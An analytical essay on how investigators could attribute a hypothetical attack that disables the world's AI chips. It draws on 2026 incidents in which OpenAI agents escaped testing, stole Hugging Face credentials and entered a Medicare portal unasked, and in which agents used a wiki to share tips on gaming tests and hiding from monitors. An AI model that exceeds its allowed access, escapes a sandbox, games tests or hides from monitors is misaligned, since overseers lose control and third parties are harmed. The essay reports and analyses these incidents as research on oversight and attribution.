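Planted evidence would work only against a suspect who could plausibly have carried out the attack. Investigators would not believe a forged clue that blamed the teenagers who hacked TalkTalk for destroying the world's compute. But if the suspects were two leading AI developers, a forged log or a few copied lines of code might decide which one investigators blamed. Kaspersky exposed the forgery in Olympic Destroyer by checking it against the rest of the program. If the attack left only disabled chips and a single clue, investigators would have little to check that clue against.

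## What AI-driven intrusions in 2025 and 2026 revealed about their authors

People chose the targets in all the attacks described so far, even when they used somebody else's tools. But in July 2026, AI models built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. This is the closest case to a real test of capability inference, because Hugging Face knows AI well and could see that its intruder was unusual, and the intruder turned out to come from a leading developer.

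### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had reduced their safeguards to find out the most they could do. The models got out of the test environment and went looking for the answers, which they thought Hugging Face might hold. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. The technical report that OpenAI published in August fills in most of what followed:

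- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: A security alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected behaviour by models on the company's own systems. They saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: Staff found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and similar keys) among files the models had stored elsewhere, and got in touch again.
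- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials revoked, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because its intruder had used them. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

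In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had said it didn't know which model the attacker used, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and jailbreaking means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and modify. Both possibilities were reasonable. Afonin notes in *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (2026) that on 17 July American government evaluators published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. They found that it was about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and would help develop attacks.

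Both possibilities suggest that an outsider had obtained a model and aimed it at Hugging Face. Neither covers the true explanation, which was that a developer's own test had gone wrong.

Nobody seems to have publicly named OpenAI before it came forward, though a stray comment may have gone unnoticed. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that Hugging Face had not attributed the attack or identified the model. OpenAI's staff don't appear to have suspected their employer either. Afonin recounts that on 17 July Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted that people would notice the danger of open models when an agent "escaped from a Chinese lab". Ball was making a general point, not discussing Hugging Face, but OpenAI's models had already escaped by then.

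An unreleased model did most of the damage. OpenAI had built it for internal research and never meant to sell it, and only a few employees used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use in a more restricted form, played a smaller part. Hugging Face could hardly have named a model that outsiders didn't know existed, but it could still have suspected OpenAI, because it was common knowledge that OpenAI was a leading developer and that such companies have better models than the ones they sell.

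### How the companies made the connection

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing traces. The stolen credentials matched, and so did an account the models had used for storage at another company. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

The server's name pointed the victim directly to the culprit, but it was ambiguous by itself because an outside attacker might have broken into OpenAI first and continued from there. Karen's hijacked computer in Lin's example would have left the same kind of trace. The credentials resolved the ambiguity because OpenAI could show that its own models had collected them.

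The intruder's behaviour was another clue. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, said the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets and did not look for anything a human attacker could sell. His colleague Adrien Carreira told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it chose a setting that only simulated the result. Hugging Face also thought the agent ran on software made for security research.

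These clues could have pointed to the right explanation more strongly than the intruder's skill. As an invented example, suppose investigators had started with a 1% chance that a developer's test had gone wrong and a 99% chance that the intruder was an ordinary attacker. If half of runaway tests would involve a search for cybersecurity exercises, but only 2% of ordinary attacks would, finding such a search would raise the 1% to about 20%. The intruder's skill would have raised that chance much less, because ordinary attackers could get good models too. A 20% chance would have justified asking each leading developer to check its records.

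OpenAI says it didn't know its models had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July. That claim comes mostly from the company, which would look worse if it had known earlier. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". According to the later technical report, which is less flattering, the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and concerned OpenAI's own systems.

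There are still good reasons to believe OpenAI. Forlini cites a Reuters report that the company realised only after Hugging Face's disclosure. The models also kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, and the company would surely have stopped them if it had understood what they were doing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen part of the problem in late May, when it noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of what the team had found. A large developer can therefore be responsible for an attack while its leaders, its security team and the staff who saw the warning signs all believe someone else did it.

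### What the breach can't settle

Hugging Face had little time to work out who was responsible, and its priorities were to remove the intruder, replace credentials and find out what data it had lost. It disclosed the breach three days after the attack ended, and OpenAI confessed five days after that. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement, but the FBI declined to comment, and no government had time to complete an investigation before OpenAI confessed.

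If OpenAI had said nothing, investigators would probably have found it anyway. They had the server's name and the storage account, and police could have demanded records from both companies. But they would have relied on these traces rather than on the skill of the attack. OpenAI's executives didn't know about the crime, so they hadn't tried to hide it. People who planned an attack on the world's compute would be more careful about what they left behind.

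The breach also probably did not require an ability that only OpenAI had. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors network threats, says the techniques were mundane and only the autonomy was new. It also recommends some scepticism, because a company that announces its model is dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by Tom's Hardware, considered the escape a failure of OpenAI's controls.

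OpenAI called the capabilities state of the art, and its August account further supports that description, because the models had found several previously unknown flaws. In 2010, analysts took Stuxnet's use of four such flaws as a sign of a government's resources. By 2026, Hugging Face could see that an intruder was very capable and still consider that it might be a model anyone could have downloaded. As AI gets better at finding flaws, the use of a few becomes weaker evidence of an attacker's money or expertise.

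Outsiders may also have underestimated what OpenAI's models could do. SANS cited published tests in which the strongest models solved roughly 10 to 20% of such exercises. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that before the incident, its models had never correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which means they had answered each of the other 700 correctly at least once. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a task counts towards the 700 even if the models succeeded only once in many attempts, and some of those answers may have come from cheating. But an investigator who relied on published scores could easily have thought the attack was harder for an AI than it was.

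OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If some already had, Hugging Face was right not to accuse a leading developer based on skill alone. The breach is therefore weak evidence about an attack on nearly all the world's AI chips, which would be far harder. But it counts against the assumption that experts who see an exceptionally capable AI attack will immediately suspect the company with the best AI.

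### An intrusion that the victim never noticed

OpenAI's models had broken into another organisation's system three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

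OpenAI discovered the breach itself in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, almost a month later. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September.

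Australia's government learned of the attack and the attacker's identity from the same email, 83 days after the attack. On 24 July, before that email arrived, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face breach without knowing that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes security researcher Ax Sharma, who thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government had taken to detect the incident.

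The Medicare case is most useful to the thought experiment as a measure of how hard it is to search a developer's records. OpenAI's staff had to find one intrusion among billions of runs without knowing that it had happened. In the Hugging Face case, they had the stolen credentials for comparison and needed about a day. After a worldwide attack, investigators would know when the chips failed, so searching a suspect's records should be much more like the Hugging Face case.

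After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that Anthropic had found a fourth, which its AI-assisted search had initially missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. A government that asked a developer to check its records would need to know how the developer had searched before treating a negative answer as proof of innocence.

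### When outsiders named OpenAI first

In another case, outsiders did identify OpenAI. For about two months in the spring of 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective traced the agents to OpenAI. The company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported the story, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

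Anyone could edit the dormant German wiki, so the researchers didn't need to ask who was capable of doing so. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that roughly 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses. The activity also stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI.

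The first two clues were easy to fake, because anybody can choose an account name or rent Microsoft's servers. The third was better evidence, because someone trying to frame OpenAI would have had to attract visitors from the company and stop at the right moment. Unnamed OpenAI employees then told Reuters they had known about the agents for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

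As with Stuxnet and Flame, the strongest confirmation came from people who knew the secret. They took weeks to talk about an embarrassing episode on an obscure website. If dozens of governments were investigating an attack, more people might talk, and sooner, but they would also have more to fear.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. According to a summary by the software company Pinggy, the group directed Claude against about 30 organisations and automated 80 to 90% of the tactical steps. Human operators chose the targets and made the main decisions. They got Claude to cooperate partly by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic said only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

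Anthropic had an unusual advantage in identifying the attackers because they were its customers. It could read what they had asked Claude to do and follow their accounts over time. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told reporters that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour resembled those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that the targets suited the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, Chinese time, took weekends off, and seemed to pause for a Chinese holiday.

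None of this evidence was about exceptional skill. The attackers relied largely on publicly available hacking tools, and Claude sometimes reported finding things that it hadn't. Rid and Buchanan had warned that working hours are easy to fake, but a forger would have had to keep to office hours throughout the campaign and choose targets that interested Beijing.

China denied involvement, and several security specialists criticised Anthropic's report. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender said it made bold, speculative claims without verifiable evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for other defenders to look for. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

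Tentler's criticism is about how much of the work Claude did, which has little bearing on who was giving it orders. Zugec's and Beaumont's criticisms are more serious for the attribution, because outsiders couldn't check it without the traces. None of the three argued for another culprit. Anthropic may well have been right about China, but others had to take its word for it, much as they had to rely on OpenAI for the date it learned of the Hugging Face breach.

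If one of the 30 organisations had recognised Claude's work and inferred the attacker's identity from the capability used, it would have identified Anthropic, an American company that was trying to stop the attack.

### Maker, user and a model acting unasked

In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI was using a model it had trained itself, so identifying the model was enough to identify the organisation responsible. In the 2025 campaign, the model's user was an adversary of the company that had trained it.

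Anthropic's test incidents fall somewhere between these cases. Anthropic had made the models, but it was testing them with an outside firm, Irregular. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. An investigator who traced one of these intrusions to Irregular's computers would not have found the company that made the model, or anyone who wanted the attack.

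The maker of an AI model doesn't always know who is using it. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors got into Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and let colleagues use it. They reportedly asked it only for simple things such as websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. If they had used it in an attack, an investigator reasoning from capability would have suspected Anthropic and the organisations it had approved, but the culprits weren't among the approved users.

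A model can also carry out an attack that nobody asked for. Lin's scheme includes a role for the human operator who starts an intrusion, but nobody filled that role at Hugging Face. OpenAI says its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody directed them to that target, but people had told the models to attack software and had reduced their safeguards. The Medicare agent is a clearer example of a model acting unasked, because its task involved no hacking.

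Some observers object to companies using this distinction as an excuse. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), an Australian science news service, said that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility from the institutions involved. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, argued in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the phrase shifts blame from a badly run experiment to the model.

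Governments might treat an attack on the world's compute as an act of war if a developer had ordered it, but as an accident if the developer's model had acted alone. A developer that had ordered the attack would therefore have a strong reason to blame its model. Most governments would probably have dismissed that claim before July 2026, but the incidents of 2026 would make it believable.

Checking a claim that nobody ordered the attack would take far more access than outsiders had in the Hugging Face case. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI. They looked mostly at what the models did from 7 to 13 July, and their review did not extend to OpenAI's own investigation. Nolan quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who wanted dozens of fully independent investigators with as much time and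 access as they needed. Foreign governments that had lost their AI hardware would demand at least that much before they accepted the claim.

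## How many actors could have the capability

Governments have to know which developer to search before they can search its records, and the attack's difficulty helps them identify that developer only if few others could have managed it. Nobody has a test for the ability to disable the world's AI chips, but researchers measure how far apart the best AI models are in general skill and in hacking, which gives a rough idea of how long one developer stays ahead.

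### The leading developers

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). All three are closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI had found in May that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), which at the same rate put it about ten weeks ahead of October's top score.

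The joint leaders also tied at 171 on a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity. Their companies' April models had been close too, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scoring 165 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 162. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, counts those two models among the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023. If someone had used this new level of skill in an attack in May, investigators would have had at least two companies to suspect.

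A company's latest release can be a poor guide to its position. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, nine points below Gemini 4 Argon's score a few weeks later. Flash models are Google's cheaper line, so the comparison exaggerates Google's progress, but an outsider who relied on the September score would have judged Google to be more than four months further behind than it was.

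A comment under Critch's 2022 post on pivotal acts gives another reason to expect short leads. The commenter wrote that a developer that finds it can destroy every competing AI project should conclude that AI is arriving very soon and that everyone else is close behind, and thought this might justify acting. If everyone else is that close, the developer wouldn't be the only possible suspect for long.

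One respondent doubted that such an ability would mean AI was progressing especially fast, since the AI might just have spent a month finding flaws in common software. In that case there would be even more suspects, because people without the best AI find flaws too. If progress were very fast, a lead of a few weeks might give one developer an ability that nobody else had.

### Models that anyone can download

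The suspect set can grow suddenly when a company publishes an open-weight model, because anyone with enough hardware can then run it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It takes the best open-weight model's score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it.

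On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's files on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry made a similar comparison for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5 from April. In mid-October, the best open-weight model was therefore about as capable at cybersecurity as closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

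AISI tests models on its own hacking exercises. In July it estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its later results, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the gap has broadly held. The table lists the models matched in each comparison.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
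| General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| General index, best American open-weight model | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Newer, better protected networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

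Anthropic has given similar figures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could develop sophisticated attacks on software without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Mythos Preview, five months earlier. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and may want the model to sound dangerous, but AISI and Epoch AI found gaps of about the same length.

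### Why a lead on tests is a poor measure of attack ability

How far open models lag depends heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have prepared their models for the public tests, deliberately or not. If so, the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar target. The whole world's AI hardware would be an unfamiliar target, because nobody has practised on anything like it.

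AISI's simulated networks are closer to a real attack than separate exercises are. One of them has about 20 computers, and a model must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. But nobody defends that network during the attack, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. A worldwide attack would have to succeed against alert defenders at hundreds of sites. The leading model's advantage could be much larger in such an attack than on the tests.

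These figures may also not hold in future. GLM-5.3 took six or seven months to reach the level of the spring's closed models, but nobody knows how long open-weight models will take to reach the 171 that the leaders scored in October. AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5, a later model than the two that made those jumps. Still, a developer's lead could last longer than usual if rivals couldn't work out how it had made its next breakthrough.

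An attack would also require a minimum level of capability, which a gap in months doesn't measure. Suppose, for illustration, that it required a score of 175 on the cybersecurity index. Neither of October's leaders would have been good enough, so their 11-point lead over GLM-5.3 wouldn't have mattered. The first developer to reach 175 would be the only AI developer on the list of suspects, even if a rival had 174. If the attack required only 155, anyone able to run GLM-5.3 would already be a suspect. Investigators would have to estimate the requirement from the damage, and a small error could add or remove most of the suspects.

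An attacker who downloads a model would also need people able to direct the work, and might need a lot of chips to run many copies at once. Few of those who could download Kimi have both. But smaller attacks have become cheap. In a controlled test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

Official assessments can therefore sound more contradictory than they are. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. But CAISI, the American government's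 AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A criminal may be able to rob a company without the strongest model, but an attack on the world's compute might require it.

### What outsiders can't see

Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Outsiders rarely see data on Anthropic's private models, but in December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

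Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to the Chinese press report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2 in general ability. OpenAI had published a similar chart two weeks earlier, which also included an unreleased model from November.

Kaplan says that developers rarely share such data. These charts would also be of limited use to investigators, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability.

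Anthropic's August model was still unreleased in December, so a developer can evidently keep a model private for about as long as the public gaps last. The real lead is the public gap plus the time the apparent leader kept its model private, minus the time its rival did. Suppose developer A releases a model one month before developer B releases an equally good one. If A finished its model one month before releasing it and B finished four months before, B had the ability two months before A.

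Investigators who ranked developers by their public models would suspect A more than B, even though B had been capable of the attack for longer. They might overlook B altogether if it had released nothing. This concern is real, since an internal OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

But secrecy also lets every developer deny having the ability. After an attack on the world's chips, even a guilty developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that none of its released models could have carried it out, and not mention its unreleased ones. An innocent developer would struggle to prove that its unreleased models were no more capable, because a failed test shows only that a model didn't succeed under those conditions. AISI, for example, thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it didn't try every way of improving their performance.

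Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold evidence that might clear them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders couldn't check most of the evidence for them. A government that had lost its AI hardware would be unlikely to accept a similar report as proof that Anthropic was innocent.

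Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders can't currently see what happens inside these companies. It proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their compute. This information would help outsiders notice when a developer was progressing unusually fast, but it wouldn't show whether the developer's best model could carry out a particular attack.

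#### Secret state programmes

A state could hide an ability for much longer than a company that needs to sell products. The NSA and IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, in the 1970s, but academics didn't publish it until around 1990. For about 15 years, anyone who judged the NSA's abilities by the published literature would have underestimated them.

A secret AI programme would be harder to hide than a mathematical idea, because it needs chips, electricity and a large staff. But it may need fewer chips than outsiders think. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 arithmetic operations each. About 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could do that many operations in three months. Those chips would make up less than 0.2% of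 the world's compute at the end of 2025, and smugglers may have taken more chips than that to China in 2024.

That figure covers one training run. Another programme would probably need much more compute, because it would also have to run experiments and Anthropic's methods are secret. Still, investigators couldn't rule out a state just because it had no famous AI company or giant data centre. The state might also combine an ordinary model with software flaws its spies had collected over many years, an advantage that doesn't appear in any comparison of models.

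### Suppliers, insiders and thieves

Some organisations already have access to a large share of the world's AI hardware. Chip makers write some of the software their products depend on, cloud companies control the machines they rent out, and other companies distribute software updates to customers in many countries. These organisations wouldn't need the best AI to misuse their access.

One supplier's mistake can disable millions of computers. In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand.

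The computers failed because of a programming error sent out through CrowdStrike's existing update channel. Someone who knew only how many had failed might have inferred that a state with exceptional hackers was responsible. The cause was soon clear because the computers all ran CrowdStrike's software and the company quickly admitted the mistake.

The outage is only a rough guide to an attack on AI chips. It affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers and no machines running Linux, the operating system on most AI servers. A supplier can also reach only the machines that use its products. Nvidia's software, for example, doesn't run on Google's or Huawei's chips.

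Investigators could use the pattern of which chips failed to look for a supplier. If every Nvidia chip failed and every Huawei chip survived, they would first suspect Nvidia, its staff or somebody who had broken into the company, and only then an AI developer. If chips of every design failed in every company's data centres, they would have to find a supplier common to all the data centres, or conclude that the attacker had got past each kind of protection separately.

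At least one government has already suspected a chip maker of being able to disable its chips remotely. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. According to the regulator, American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator also noted that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to include location tracking.

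Nvidia denied that its chips contained a backdoor (a hidden means of access) or could be switched off remotely. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that building one in would help hackers. The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence, and China also wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, which gave it a separate reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips.

Even if the allegation was false, the dispute would probably lead Chinese investigators to strongly suspect Nvidia and the American government at first after a worldwide attack, no matter which company had the best AI. If Huawei's chips also failed, that would weaken the suspicion but might not remove it. If a chip maker ever did add a remote shutdown feature, Reber's warning implies that investigators would also have to consider anyone who might have stolen control of it.

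An insider could misuse an organisation's access without its leaders knowing, or take its secrets elsewhere. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022, according to American prosecutors. Google didn't discover the copying until late 2023. A jury convicted Ding in 2026. The files would not have let anyone disable the world's compute, but the case shows that a leading company can go more than a year without noticing that an insider has copied detailed information about its AI hardware.

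The measured gaps would not matter if someone stole a model. A state whose own models were six months behind could catch up immediately by stealing the leader's files, although it would need enough chips to run them. The thief might even get an unreleased model. A company that noticed the theft could clear itself by reporting it, but might be reluctant to admit that it had lost control of something so dangerous.

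### How long an ability would point to one developer

The scores from 2026 suggest that an AI developer might be the only one with a new ability for a few weeks to three months. In April, two companies released models with greatly improved hacking skills. Google was about six weeks behind the leaders in October, and Fable 5.2's record in November gave it a lead of about ten weeks.

The ability would probably appear in an open-weight model within another few months. For hacking, the whole delay has been measured at about four to seven months. Once such a model was available, every state and large company with enough chips would be a plausible suspect, and the attack's difficulty would no longer help investigators choose among them.

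These estimates count from the first release. A developer that kept its model private for three months could be the only one with the ability for up to six months, but outsiders wouldn't know when that period had begun. A rival with its own private model could shorten the period to nothing. The estimates also assume that the ability to disable nearly all the world's AI chips would spread as fast as the skills in the tests. It might spread more slowly because it is much harder, but no one has data on that.

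A successful attack would also stop the ability from spreading further, because rivals would have no chips to train or run their models on. The number of suspects would depend on how long the attacker waited after the ability first appeared. If the attack came within weeks, investigators might have only one AI developer to consider, along with any state programmes, suppliers, insiders and thieves they couldn't rule out. To work out the delay, they would need the dates of each developer's private models, and the suspects would hold those records.

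## What denial achieves when the author is widely known

Governments often know who was behind an operation but don't respond openly, and the sponsor often gains something by refusing to admit it. People who argue that an attacker who disabled the world's AI hardware could not stay hidden expect arrest or retaliation once the attacker is identified. If the same happened after such an attack as after these other operations, being identified would harm the attacker much less than they assume.

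### Open secrets

"Plausible deniability" means that a government can deny its part in an operation and be believed. It became official American policy in 1948, but *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that it was often a fiction. The paper describes many famous covert operations as "implausibly deniable", meaning that the sponsor's role was apparent but the sponsor didn't acknowledge it. American newspapers wrote about the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen.

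British officials had drawn a similar distinction by 1964. In an "untraceable" operation, nobody would suspect Britain, or at worst nobody could prove its role. In a "deniable" one, people would probably suspect Britain and might have some evidence, but ministers could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations without it being politically unworkable. An attacker with a unique capability can't expect its operation to be untraceable, but the operation might still be deniable.

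*Secret Wars* (2018), by the political scientist Austin Carson, offers the best-known explanation of why rivals go along with such denials. Its main example is the air war over Korea. Between late 1950 and spring 1953, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft guns, according to H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). American intelligence soon noticed. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes memos from 1951 and 1952 which concluded that a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union was under way. Yet the American government kept the Soviet role secret for about half a century.

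Carson thinks both governments wanted to keep the war limited. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were shooting down their airmen, they might have demanded an attack on the Soviet Union. The Soviets' effort to hide their role also suggested to American leaders that Moscow didn't want a wider war. Carson calls this "collusion", though it is mostly tacit. He argues that refusing to acknowledge an operation can help even after the press has exposed it, because the refusal still signals restraint.

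His explanation fits 12 of the 16 interventions he studied. But he limited the theory to local conflicts that had not already grown into large wars, so this figure can't show how often secrecy fails to prevent such wars. John Schuessler, a reviewer in the H-Diplo roundtable, adds that the great powers could accept losing these conflicts. He doubts the same would happen in a US-China war over Taiwan, where the stakes are much higher.

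Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, found that states accused of cyber operations typically refuse to comment or give a "non-denial denial", which sounds like a denial but isn't one. They argue that this helps keep a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that the state was responsible. Rivals may see a state that deliberately remains a suspect as more capable and determined, and the state avoids the risks of a confession.

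### Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor

Israel's 2007 bombing of a reactor in the Syrian desert is a good test of these ideas, because few states could have flown past Syria's air defences to destroy it and even fewer had a reason to.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, and INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* records that Bush refused. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, later told Ynetnews that his analysts had expected President Bashar al-Assad to start an all-out war if the United States attacked, but Mossad's head, Meir Dagan, thought Assad would hold back.

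The Israeli army consulted psychologists who had profiled Assad for years. They argued that publicly claiming the strike would corner him, and that he might not retaliate if Israel avoided doing so. Israeli security officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial", according to an account quoted in The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria*. Israel bombed the site on 6 September and said nothing official about its role until March 2018.

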